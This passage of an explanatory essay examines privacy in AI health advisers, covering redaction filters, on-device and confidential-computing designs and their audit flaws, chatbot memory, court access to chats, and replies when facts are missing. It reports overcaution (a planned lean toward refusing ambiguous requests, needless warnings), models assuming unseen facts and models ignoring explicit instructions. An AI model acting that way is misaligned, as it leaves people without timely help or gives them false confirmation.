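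Simple find-and-replace is riskier, especially after substitution. Suppose a filter changes warfarin to cetirizine before sending a question. If the cloud model replies that ibuprofen is fine with cetirizine, a program that swaps the original drug back in would tell the person that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. A filter for a health adviser should therefore never invent a medicine or a diagnosis. If it has to hide one, it should leave a marker, which can prompt the cloud model to ask about it.

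### Filters that leave health facts alone

The safest filters for health advice may be the ones that attempt less. In August 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run in a web browser. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, list the eight kinds of information it detects:

- names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers
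- account numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, and passwords or other credentials

None of the filter's categories covers health, so it should remove "Alex Moore" and leave "I take warfarin". This is close to the distinction between identity and context that most public guidance misses. But the filter counts birth years as identifying dates, so it could remove "born in 1944", and with it the information that the user is over 75, though it would probably leave "I'm 82".

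De Bourcy and colleagues warn that in medical settings, a detail the filter misses can expose someone, while too much redaction can remove context needed for a decision. They also say the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity. A rare disease and a small town can identify someone even without a name, particularly if the company already knows whose account the message came from. *Redakto* (2026), another redaction tool, reports little loss of usefulness in most cases, but this overall result can obscure the few cases in which the tool removed mention of a prescription.

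More ambitious filters depend heavily on the local model. *PrivScope* (2026) scores whether the cloud model needs each detail and makes the sensitive ones vaguer, but its results varied with the local model that prepared the request. *POLAR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can complete a task without revealing protected facts, found that open models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, the sizes people are most likely to run themselves, trailed the leading models. Larger models in the same family weren't always better, so careful training may close some of the gap.

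Letting users approve each edit can help, but they may not notice the filter's mistakes. When 12 ChatGPT users tried Rescriber, the GPT-4o version removed more unnecessary information than the version using a small local model, yet participants liked the two about equally. They also cared more about catching every sensitive detail than about avoiding false alarms. That preference makes sense for names and addresses, but if the filter wrongly flags a prescription, the user could delete a fact the AI needs to give safe advice with one click. The filter should therefore warn users before letting them delete it.

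## Processing and storing sensitive facts

An AI can't take a person's warfarin use into account unless some computer processes that fact, even if a filter removes the person's name. Engineers have four main ways to limit who else can read such facts. They can run the model on the person's own device, or keep the facts there and send only general questions to a larger model. They can process the facts in a data center, on hardware designed to prevent its operator from reading them. In principle, they can also compute on data that stay encrypted throughout.

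### A model on the person's own device

When the whole model runs on a phone, it can answer a question like "I take warfarin. What can I take for a headache?" without sending it off the phone. No AI company receives the question, so none can train on it, leak it or hand it to a court. The person still has to trust the phone's maker, the app's developer and anyone who can unlock the phone. An automatic backup could also copy the conversation to a server.

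Phones can run only fairly small models, and Apple's software sends harder tasks off the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced what Apple's AI features do on a Mac in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Proofreading stayed on the device, but summarizing a text went to Apple's servers. The operating system made this choice without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything local. Users can, however, turn on a report of the requests that leave their device.

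The evidence on how much worse small models are at giving advice is indirect. In the medical benchmark described earlier, a small local model with the private facts beat a large cloud model without them, but the two together did much better than the small one did alone.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, compared how well newer models recognize sensitive facts in a message, as a careful adviser must. Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers ran locally, found 82% of the sensitive categories that human reviewers had marked, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%. The gap in the quality of their advice could well be wider, because noticing that a message mentions a medicine is easier than working out what the medicine rules out. Neither test covers financial advice.

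A private adviser can be more dangerous if it makes more mistakes. Suppose, using invented rates, that a cloud model overlooks the interaction with ibuprofen in 1% of conversations where someone has mentioned warfarin, and a local model overlooks it in 5%. If a dangerous recommendation counts as a loss of 100, as in the earlier headache calculation, the average loss is 1 with the cloud model and 5 with the local one. Adding the disclosure loss of 1 assumed earlier for people on a blood thinner raises the cloud model's total to 2, which is still less than the local model's 5.

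But people may tell a local model more. Suppose a share p of them would hide the warfarin from the cloud model, and that hiding it always leads the model to recommend ibuprofen. The cloud model's average loss from bad advice is then (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100 = 1 + 99p, which is greater than 5 once p exceeds about 4%. The weaker model could therefore be safer even if a fairly small share of people withhold the fact. To choose between the models, a developer has to measure what people hold back as well as how accurate the models are.

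### Keeping the facts local and asking general questions

A split design tries to get a large model's knowledge without sending it the facts. For the headache question, it could work like this:

1. The local model reads "I take warfarin" and keeps it on the phone.
2. It asks the cloud model which common medicines and conditions make each over-the-counter painkiller unsafe.
3. The cloud model replies with a general table that covers blood thinners, ulcers, kidney disease, pregnancy and so on.
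4. The local model finds the entry for warfarin and writes the reply.

A filter sends an edited version of the person's own message, whereas here the cloud model receives a question anyone with a headache might ask. A more specific question, such as "Which painkillers are safe with warfarin?", would reveal warfarin use even without a name attached. A broader question reveals less but gets a longer answer, and the small model has to pick out the relevant part.

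This approach suits simple lists of interactions but works badly when the right advice depends on many facts at once, because the table becomes too large. Ten yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the cloud model can't usefully write advice for each. The local model then has to do the difficult reasoning itself, which the design was meant to avoid.

The person has to trust the local model to write questions that don't reveal the fact and to apply the answers correctly. The cloud company still learns that the account holder asked about painkillers. The reply also takes longer because the local model runs before and after the cloud model. In the medical benchmark, the local and cloud models wrote each answer together, so their high score doesn't show that a design restricted to general questions would do as well.

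### Confidential computing in the cloud

Confidential computing lets a large model process the fact itself. The server's processor encrypts the memory of an isolated program and blocks the operator's other software from reading it. Before the phone sends anything, it requests a signed statement from the processor of which software is running, a step called remote attestation. If that software isn't on an approved list, the phone doesn't send the message.

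Apple introduced the first large system of this kind for phones, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which applies the same idea to whole conversations with its chatbot in WhatsApp. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes the path of a request:

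1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp.
2. It connects to Meta through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the message, and Meta receives the encrypted message without the address.
3. The phone checks the chip's signed statement against a public log that a third company, Cloudflare, maintains.
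4. It encrypts "I take warfarin" with a temporary key that only the phone and the protected server hold.
5. The protected server decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the reply. It doesn't keep access to the text after the session.

In step 5, a computer in Meta's data center has the readable text, whereas no server does when two people message each other on WhatsApp. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) calls the new design the closest available equivalent to that protection for a model too large to run on a phone. Users have to trust the chip makers and the correctness of the software, and they have to trust Meta and the relay company not to combine what they know. If the chatbot searches the web, the search isn't linked to the user's identity, but a search engine still receives the search terms. Users can turn web search off.

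Apple's approach is similar. A device proves to an identity service that it may use the system, then exchanges that proof for a batch of single-use tokens that don't reveal who the user is. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptography can force a server to delete data it has read, so deletion depends on the server's software. Apple therefore publishes that software, and researchers can run it themselves.

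Google's design requires more trust in the company itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The reviewers found strong protection against a rogue employee, but a central Google service authorizes every server that handles user data, so Google as an organization could authorize a modified server that copied people's questions. Google also designs the chips that run the model. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could always add a hidden way for data to get out. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised more outside inspection in later releases.

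Apple has tried to spread this trust across several companies. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centers on Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors for parts that could expose user data if someone tampered with them, and it keeps a permanent ledger of all the hardware. It planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

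The protected hardware doesn't have to make answers worse, because the same model can run inside it. Google uses it for its latest Gemini models. But Apple's earlier server model was noticeably weaker than its competitors. Dittmar and colleagues ran standard exam-style tests on it between December 2025 and March 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 17 to 23 points higher on the easier test. The gap was wider on the harder test, where Apple's model often gave several answers to health and biology questions that called for one. When it got stuck in a loop, users typically waited 22 seconds and got no answer. These scores show the risk of choosing an adviser for its privacy alone, but they don't describe Apple's current quality, because Apple has since announced new models based on Gemini technology.

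### Flaws in protected systems

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine its system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. Four examples show how a server could pass the phone's check and still be unsafe:

| Flaw | What it could have allowed | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
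| The server loaded some settings after the chip had recorded which software was running | An insider could add code that saved every message | Strict limits on what the settings can contain |
| The check didn't cover the tables that describe the server's hardware | A fake device could read protected memory | The startup software now verifies the tables |
| The phone believed the chip's own claim about its security updates | A chip with known weaknesses could pass as up to date | The phone checks a certificate signed by the chip maker |
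| The chip's signed statement wasn't tied to a particular connection | A fake server could reuse one stolen statement indefinitely | Each statement now works for only one connection |

Meta fixed all the severe problems before launch and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits considers the basic approach sound but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

Dittmar and colleagues found weaknesses in the tokens that Apple uses to keep requests anonymous. An extra value attached to each token lets the server handling the requests work out which ones came from the same device. The server could connect a question about warfarin with a later one about abortion, although it wouldn't learn the person's name from the token. The researchers could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. They didn't gain access to anyone else's messages. In June, they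 said that Apple had clarified its documentation but left the protocol and its checks unchanged.

Researchers with physical access to a server have broken the protections of AMD and Intel chips. Meta acknowledges that when a model runs across several of the Nvidia chips it uses, data travel between them unencrypted. It considers interception difficult because the connection is very fast and nobody sells equipment for tapping it. Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of traffic through the relay in Google's system might identify a user under particular conditions, though they rated this hard to exploit.

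For someone asking about a headache, these attacks are a much smaller worry than using an ordinary chatbot from a company whose policy lets its staff read the conversation. The attacks are a more serious worry for a journalist or an activist whose opponents can afford to attack a data center.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server never has the readable text. The phone encrypts "I take warfarin" with a key that never leaves the phone. The server runs the model on the encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted reply, which only the phone can decrypt. The person must still trust the phone's software and rely on the company to run a good model, but the company's staff and chip suppliers can't read the message or the reply.

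A related method, multi-party computation, splits the data between companies. The stroke score CHADS2 gives a simple illustration. Someone with hypertension (1 point) and a previous stroke (2 points) could have their phone split each value into two random-looking digits whose sum ends in the right number:

- Hypertension: 7 goes to company A and 4 to company B, because 7 + 4 = 11, which ends in 1.
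- Stroke: 5 goes to company A and 7 to company B, because 5 + 7 = 12, which ends in 2.

Company A adds 7 and 5 and returns the last digit, 2. Company B adds 4 and 7 and returns 1. The phone adds the two results and gets 3, the correct score. Neither company can learn anything about the answers from its own digits, but the two could recover the answers by combining their digits.

A phone could easily add these numbers itself, so the example shows only the principle. A language model needs billions of multiplications for each reply, which are much harder to do on split or encrypted data. Anderson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the best known methods were too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude. Even a 10,000-fold slowdown would turn a five-second reply into a 14-hour wait. They expected practical systems to keep processing readable text for the foreseeable future.

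### What the provider can no longer see

Suppose someone tells a chatbot over several evenings that they have stopped taking their medicine and are giving away their belongings. An ordinary provider can have software flag the conversation for an employee to read, but employees can't read it if the model runs on the person's phone or inside protected hardware.

Christakis and Swire explain that some safeguards still work: Meta's model can refuse dangerous requests or direct people to expert help, and separate safety software checks messages inside the protected server. Meta never sees the results, and it designed the system so that even the amount of traffic wouldn't reveal them. But as in ordinary chatbots, such software tends to miss ambiguous messages and dangers that build up gradually. Incognito Chat also loses the conversation when the user leaves, so it can't connect one conversation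 with the next.

How much this matters depends on how well companies use the access they have. OpenAI could read its users' conversations before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, and controversially did not alert the police. Christakis notes that the public knows almost nothing about companies' criteria for referrals, how many they make or how often those referrals are wrong. Some people disclose a crisis only because they believe nobody will send the police. An adviser could instead offer to call a crisis line or a friend with the person's agreement, which doesn't require the company to read anything.

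The loss to research on everyday mistakes may be greater. Someone on warfarin who receives a clear, friendly recommendation of ibuprofen may not know that the combination is dangerous, and so has no reason to complain. Incognito Chat lets users send Meta exchanges they consider wrong or harmful, but these reports will mostly contain errors that users can recognize.

Protected hardware could count such mistakes without showing anyone the conversations. Google's design already allows this kind of analysis, and its staff see only anonymous statistics, such as totals with random noise added to hide any one person's contribution. An adviser could count how often it recommended ibuprofen after someone had mentioned a blood thinner. Noise of about 10 would barely affect a count of 2,000, but it would hide a failure that had happened three times. Developers could also count only the mistakes they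 had thought to look for.

Researchers could ask people to donate conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, but people can donate only those they still have. Adomonline's *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot*, which carries BBC reporting, describes the concern that disappearing chats could destroy evidence that an AI contributed to a death. Christakis and Swire add that a company that can't read conversations is harder to sue over what it knew. Families could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous, so courts would look more closely at how the company designed and tested it.

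Saving a copy on the user's own device would preserve the evidence without giving the company access to it, but a violent partner or the police could find the copy there. The user should therefore decide whether to keep one.

Companies may also compensate for what they can't see by making the model refuse more. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that Incognito Chat would lean toward refusing requests that could be interpreted as harmful. Someone asking whether they have taken too much acetaminophen needs an answer quickly, and a refusal could delay treatment.

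### What assistants keep between conversations

A language model doesn't retain a conversation once it has replied. The app around it creates the memory, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. The app saves past messages in a searchable form, looks for ones related to a new question and adds them to the prompt. The sentence "I take warfarin" may therefore exist in the chat history, in a saved memory and in the company's logs, and deleting one copy doesn't necessarily delete the others.

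Few people know what each memory control does. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a test assistant with ordinary memory settings and asked them to imagine they didn't want it to keep something they had disclosed. Only three found the memory management page without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant deleted both the memory and the chat and still wasn't sure the information was gone.

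Companies' rules make this harder to understand. Christakis found several surprises in the February 2026 policies of the five chatbots he compared:

- At two or more of them, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply overrode the user's choice not to allow training, for the entire conversation.
- At one, agreeing to training extended storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deleted the chat.
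- Some conversations that employees had reviewed could remain for up to three years after the user deleted them, and safety scores for seven.

OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States that month. If a user had memory turned on, OpenAI could use past chats to choose which advertisements to show. A person might turn on memory so that the adviser remembers a prescription, without expecting it to affect advertising. Christakis recommends letting people keep their history without agreeing to training or longer storage.

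Most major chatbots also have a temporary mode that keeps a conversation out of memory. The user has to choose it at the start, but someone who begins with a question about dinner may not expect to end up discussing a miscarriage. The company may still keep the text for a short time to check for misuse of the service.

### When courts and police get the records

A stored conversation can become evidence, even in a case that doesn't involve the person who wrote it. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing lawyers in a copyright case. According to Christakis, the demand grew to more than 100 million within three months. The conversations had identifying details removed, but a long account of an illness or a divorce can identify someone even without a name.

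People who file lawsuits can also have their chatbot conversations exposed. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, by Waldvogel and De Vynck, describes a teenager who sued social media companies over harm to his mental health and had his private chatbot conversations made public in the case. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. That is few compared with the number of users, though a search of public cases would miss conversations that lawyers obtained but never cited. The court in *Heppner* ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He had used the chatbot to prepare reports on his defense strategy, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026).

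Police can obtain records with a court order or a warrant. Stanford CIS (2026) describes an affidavit in which a federal agent appeared to treat ChatGPT prompts and replies like stored emails under US communications law. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that police should always need a warrant to obtain prompts and replies. Christakis warns of broader demands, in which investigators ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. Such a demand would worry someone asking about abortion in a state that bans it far more than someone asking about a headache.

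Deleting a conversation may not help if investigators have already told the company to preserve its records. Such a request can also require the company to keep temporary chats it would otherwise delete. The main legal advantage of confidential computing and on-device models is that a company that never had readable text has much less to hand over, although investigators can still search the user's phone.

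### What an assistant should forget

*What should AI forget?*, published in October 2026, is the most detailed study of what people want an AI to forget. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 categories, including familiar ones such as health, money and legal proceedings, and others that rarely appear in privacy laws, such as negative self-image, traumatic experiences and emotionally vulnerable disclosures. Many of these people had needed to share the information to get help, but wanted the assistant to use it once and not keep it.

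FENCE, a research prototype, lets users choose which categories of information to protect, and a model on their own computer checks each message. If a message fits a protected category, the assistant can still use it in the current conversation but won't add that conversation to its memory. The conversation also disappears from the app after 24 hours by default, though users can change this for any conversation.

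In a test with the same 15 participants, 12 found FENCE's memory easier to understand than ordinary controls, and most trusted it more. FENCE didn't significantly reduce the mental effort of managing memory. The test lasted about an hour and used invented scenarios, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using FENCE or whether it would make the advice they get safer. The prototype still sends every conversation to Gemini, its main model, so it doesn't hide anything from Google.

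FENCE's default settings could be dangerous in a health adviser. They protect all 15 categories, including health, so an assistant would forget a user's drug allergy. For example, a user might mention a penicillin allergy in March while asking about a rash, then ask in November whether they can take leftover amoxicillin for a sore throat. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, and a severe allergic reaction can kill. An assistant that remembered the allergy could warn them even if they didn't know the two drugs were related.

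A past crisis usually calls for the opposite treatment. Suppose the same person told the assistant about having suicidal thoughts during a divorce, and two years later asks for help with a household budget. The memory doesn't improve the budget, but an ex-partner's lawyer could seek it in a custody dispute, or a new partner who shares the account could see it. Stored memories can also make a model's replies worse, as the earlier experiments showed. A recent crisis is different because it could change the answer to a question about sleeping pills the following week.

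The allergy is worth keeping because it lasts for years, could change the answers to many later questions and would cause little harm if someone else learned of it. The crisis becomes less relevant with time, but its exposure may remain just as harmful. A single rule for "health" would treat both facts the same way. Several FENCE participants also wanted to be able to exclude parts of a conversation rather than the whole thing. An assistant could save "allergic to penicillin" as a separate fact, with the date and the person's permission, and let the rest of the conversation expire.

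The phone could store the allergy and send it to a protected server only with questions about medicines. Meta's system keeps nothing between sessions, so without a record on the phone, the person has to mention the allergy every time. Stored facts that can change, such as a prescription, should expire, or the assistant should check them again.

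## Answering when facts stay missing

An adviser often has to reply without a fact that could change its advice. The person with the headache might choose "I'd rather not say" when asked about blood thinners, or a filter might replace the drug's name with a marker. The adviser then has partial context, meaning that some safety-relevant facts are missing because the person withheld them, software removed them or nobody asked.

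A refusal or a marker shows that something is missing, but facts can also disappear without any sign. ChatGPT may cut part of a conversation that grows too long for the model to process. Users may not realize which parts the model can still see, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Someone who mentioned warfarin an hour ago may assume that the model still knows about it. An adviser with no record of a fact should therefore treat it as unknown rather than assume it is false.

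### Six possible replies

An adviser that is missing a fact can do one of six things:

- *Answer outright*: make one recommendation as if the fact didn't matter.
- *Give a safe default*: recommend something acceptable for every plausible value of the fact.
- *Give a conditional answer*: offer different advice for different values and let the reader apply the right branch privately.
- *Ask once more*: try a less revealing question, or explain better why the answer matters.
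- *Defer*: pass the decision to a qualified person, such as a pharmacist.
- *Refuse*: decline to make a recommendation at all.

The choice depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be, how soon the person has to act, and whether a safe default exists.

| Situation | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact can't change the advice, or a mistake would be trivial | Answer outright | How long a tension headache usually lasts |
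| A mistake could be serious, but one option suits nearly everyone | Safe default | Which painkiller to take for a headache |
| No option suits everyone, but readers can tell which branch applies to them | Conditional answer | Whether to get checked after a mild knock to the head |
| Readers can't tell which branch applies, and there is time | Ask once more, then defer | Whether a new medicine is safe with a prescription the person won't name |
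| The person may be in immediate danger | Safe default, without more questions | Crushing chest pain |
| The law forbids a recommendation without the fact | Refuse, and explain why | Which fund to buy, when a licensed EU adviser doesn't know the client's finances |

In an emergency, further questions delay help. Someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance whatever their medical history, so a chatbot doesn't need to ask for that sensitive information. The dispatcher is trained to use it and can ask about allergies and bleeding before suggesting aspirin.

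Referring people to a professional protects privacy in a similar way when there is no emergency. A person who won't tell a chatbot about warfarin may tell a pharmacist, who has a duty of confidentiality. But many people who ask AI about their health don't follow up with a provider, so the AI should also say what to do in the meantime, such as "don't take ibuprofen until you've checked."

Asking once more makes sense if the adviser can ask for less, for example with a combined question. If the person declines again, the adviser should stop, because a third request would pressure them.

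An AI should rarely refuse to answer because a fact is missing. Someone who asked about a headache still has it after a refusal, and may take whatever is in the bathroom cabinet.

### Three replies to the headache question

Suppose the person has declined to say whether they take a blood thinner. The replies below are illustrations, and a pharmacist should check the wording before anyone uses it in a real product. An outright answer might be:

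> Take ibuprofen with food, at the dose on the packet. See a doctor if the headache lasts more than a few days.

This is the dangerous reply for someone on warfarin, and nothing in it would alert them. A safe default avoids ibuprofen:

> Acetaminophen is the safer choice, since I don't know what else you take. It's safest to follow the packet, use it only occasionally, and avoid combining it with a cold remedy that also contains it. It's important to check with a pharmacist first if you have liver disease, drink heavily or take prescription medicines. A headache that is sudden and severe or follows a blow to the head needs urgent medical help.

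A conditional answer gives the reader a way to find out whether ibuprofen is an option:

> Ibuprofen isn't safe to take without your doctor's approval if you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin (Coumadin), apixaban (Eliquis) or rivaroxaban (Xarelto). The same applies if you are pregnant, have kidney disease or have had a stomach ulcer. If you take any medicine and aren't sure what it does, it's safest to assume it's a blood thinner until a pharmacist has checked its name. If none of these warnings or the others on the packet apply to you, ibuprofen is fine at the packet dose.

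All three replies keep the person's warfarin use, irregular heartbeat and any other diagnoses private. The company learns only that the person has a headache and declined to answer a question.

The conditional answer's privacy is the easiest of the three to lose later. If the person follows up with "How much acetaminophen can I take with warfarin?", they reveal that they take warfarin. Privacy could also be lost if an app hides each branch behind a button, since a log of who tapped "I take a blood thinner" contains the same information as telling the app directly. All the branches should therefore appear in one message.

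The default can fail because it accounts only for the facts its author considered. Acetaminophen suits people on a blood thinner better than ibuprofen does, but it can harm someone with liver disease. Even for people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, the standard US label for over-the-counter acetaminophen advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first. The default also sends everyone who hits their head for urgent help, including many healthy adults who could have waited and watched for symptoms.

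The conditional answer fails if readers choose the wrong branch. Many people know a tablet as "the one for my heartbeat" and have never heard it called a blood thinner. Brand names help, but no short list is complete, and someone who doesn't find their tablet on it may conclude they are safe. The reply therefore needs a branch for people who aren't sure, and that branch has to give the cautious advice. The dangerous case should also come first, because some people stop reading as soon as they reach a drug they have at home.

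The invented values from the earlier calculation show how much misreading a conditional answer can tolerate. Ibuprofen was worth 1 to most people and −100 to the 3% who take a blood thinner, and the alternative was worth 0.9 to everyone. Suppose a share m of the people on blood thinners misread the reply and take ibuprofen. The average value of the conditional answer is then:

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × [(1 − m) × 0.9 + m × (−100)] ≈ 0.997 − 3.03m

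The safe default is worth 0.9, so the conditional answer is better only if m, the share of people on blood thinners who would choose the wrong branch, is below about 3%, or one in 31. I expect real misreading rates to be higher than that, in which case the adviser should just recommend acetaminophen. If there is no safe default and the alternative is to recommend nothing, which is worth 0, the conditional answer is worth 0.97 − 3m. It is then the better choice until about 32% of people on blood thinners misread it.

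Conditional answers work better when readers know the missing fact for certain. Suppose someone knows they have an operation and months off work coming up, and asks whether to put their savings into a share fund. An adviser can reply that money they may need within the next few years belongs in a savings account. The person can apply that advice without mentioning the operation or the time off.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

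Models differ widely in which of these replies they choose. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu gave three models the same medical cases and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by creating four versions of each, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence revealed. They didn't tell the models how much was missing.

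| Model | Gave a diagnosis | Asked for a fact | Deferred to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, without reasoning | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states, including 37 of the 50 that contained all the evidence. A developer who swaps one model for another while keeping the same instructions could therefore turn an adviser that asks too much into one that hardly ever refers anyone to a doctor.

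Yang and Wu measure the most worrying outcome with an unsafe premature decision rate:

R = (wrong diagnoses given on incomplete evidence) ÷ (all states with incomplete evidence)

They also tested Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It gave a diagnosis in 93 of the 150 incomplete states, and 23 of those diagnoses were wrong, so R = 23/150, or 15.3%. The error rate among the diagnoses alone was 23/93, or 24.7%.

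The rate is useful but easy to game, because a model that defers every case gets the best possible score, zero. It also gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a confusion between two throat infections with the same treatment. A developer should report the rate alongside the share of people who got a correct answer, and weight the errors by how much harm they could do.

Adding the option to ask didn't make Qwen clearly safer. Across all 200 states, wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, while correct ones fell from 105 to 78. When it had full evidence, wrong diagnoses dropped from nine to two, partly because Qwen often asked for more when nothing was left to reveal. The totals imply that wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28 in the states that began with incomplete evidence.

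The researchers also checked whether Qwen asked good questions. In 105 states, they compared revealing the fact Qwen had chosen with revealing a random one. Qwen gave 71 diagnoses after its chosen fact, 46 of them correct, and 60 after a random fact, 40 of them correct. Choosing the question thus produced six more correct diagnoses and five more wrong ones. The increase in total diagnoses was of borderline statistical significance, and the gain in correct ones could easily be chance.

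When an AI adviser asks one question and then answers, getting a reply may make it more likely to commit to an answer, even if the reply didn't settle anything. For example, if the person with the headache says they don't have kidney disease, it is still unknown whether they take a blood thinner.

The experiment was limited to synthetic patients who never refused to answer, and only Qwen was tested with random facts and with two options. The dataset also doesn't show which action was right in each state, so a high deferral rate could reflect good judgment or excessive caution.

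### Filling the gap with an assumption

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, September 2026) shows how models behave when they can't observe something that the person can. The team recorded 73 skin cancer patients practicing care for a mock wound while a researcher answered their questions through a voice-only assistant. Of their 171 questions, 160 needed a reply, and 67 of those (41.9%) depended on something the written procedure couldn't settle. One patient, for example, held up an object and asked, "Is this the tape?"

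With a medical professional, the researchers wrote a model reply to each question, using only the text an AI would have. In 36 replies, they described the object so that the patient could identify it, and in five they gave a test the patient could apply, such as whether the dressing completely covers the wound. Only four replies asked for clarification, and none guessed or refused.

In one test of language models on these questions, Bali and colleagues told six models not to assume anything about the patient's state that nobody had established, and to offer a description, a test or a question instead. The models still made errors on 36.3% to 59.1% of questions, averaged over three levels of background information. When a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed that it was, though it couldn't see the packet.

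Those percentages cover five kinds of error, including medical mistakes and failures to answer the question, so they don't measure how often models assumed a missing fact. In the earlier test without the special instructions, when the models had the most information, roughly a third of their errors were assumptions about what the patient had in front of them or had already finished. GPT-4o did the grading. Several of the six models are now old, but one was Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the problem isn't confined to models that are no longer available.

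Giving the models more information reduced errors overall, from 68% to 55% across the seven models in the main test, but it also created new ones. Once the models had the complete 14-step procedure, 35 replies began sending patients to a later step before they had finished the current one, and only seven stopped doing so. When a patient who was washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?", GPT-4o used the procedure to add what to do next.

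The procedure shows what should happen but doesn't confirm that it did. A medication list has the same weakness, and a model with the list may be more confident than a model without it. So even when a record is connected, the reply still has to work when a fact is uncertain.

Models can also be too cautious. One patient who had just cleaned the counter asked how the assistant knew it was clean. GPT-4o replied that it didn't know and told the patient to wipe it down. An adviser trained to be careful about missing facts could likewise keep warning someone about blood thinners after they have said they don't take any.

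Bali and colleagues suggest that an assistant choose its reply based on who can settle the uncertainty. If the patient can, the assistant should describe what to look for. If neither the patient nor the assistant can, it should say so and send the patient to someone who can. They mention privacy as one reason an assistant might not collect more information, and their approach suits a person who has declined to share. For example, the assistant can ask the person to look for the words apixaban, rivaroxaban or warfarin on their tablets, so they can check the label without reporting what it says.

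### What developers tell their models

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

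When a user declines to answer a question, respect for agency favors accepting the refusal and explaining what the missing fact would change, because the user needs to know that to choose well. Honesty requires the model to make clear that it is answering without the fact.

Older parts of the guidance also support this approach. The October 2025 version recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate". It lists wrong medication doses among the errors a model might make, and proposes that the model limit the damage by expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. It also commits OpenAI to both safeguarding privacy and giving people easy access to safety-critical information, and a conditional answer can meet both commitments.

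In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters when someone asks, "Since ibuprofen is safe for me, how often can I take it?" An AI that knows nothing about the person's other medicines has no basis for accepting that ibuprofen is safe for them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview while caring about their long-term wellbeing. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. For the headache question, accounting for the 30 people in 1,000 who take a blood thinner favors suggesting acetaminophen, even though ibuprofen would suit the other 970.

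Broad values don't tell a model what to do in difficult cases, such as when a person withholds a relevant fact and still wants a specific recommendation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one and generally solid, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Models also don't always follow published guidance. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, and in the wound-care study, models sometimes broke even an explicit instruction not to assume missing facts. Developers of health advisers should write specific rules for the facts that matter most and check that the model follows them.

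### Whether silence is a sign of risk

People with something to hide may be more likely to decline a question, so a refusal can be evidence about the answer. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30% of people on blood thinners decline to say whether they take one, and 5% of everyone else declines. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 30 on blood thinners would decline, along with about 49 of the other 970. Someone who declines would then have a 9 in 58 chance of being on a blood thinner, or about 16%, compared with 3% for people in general.

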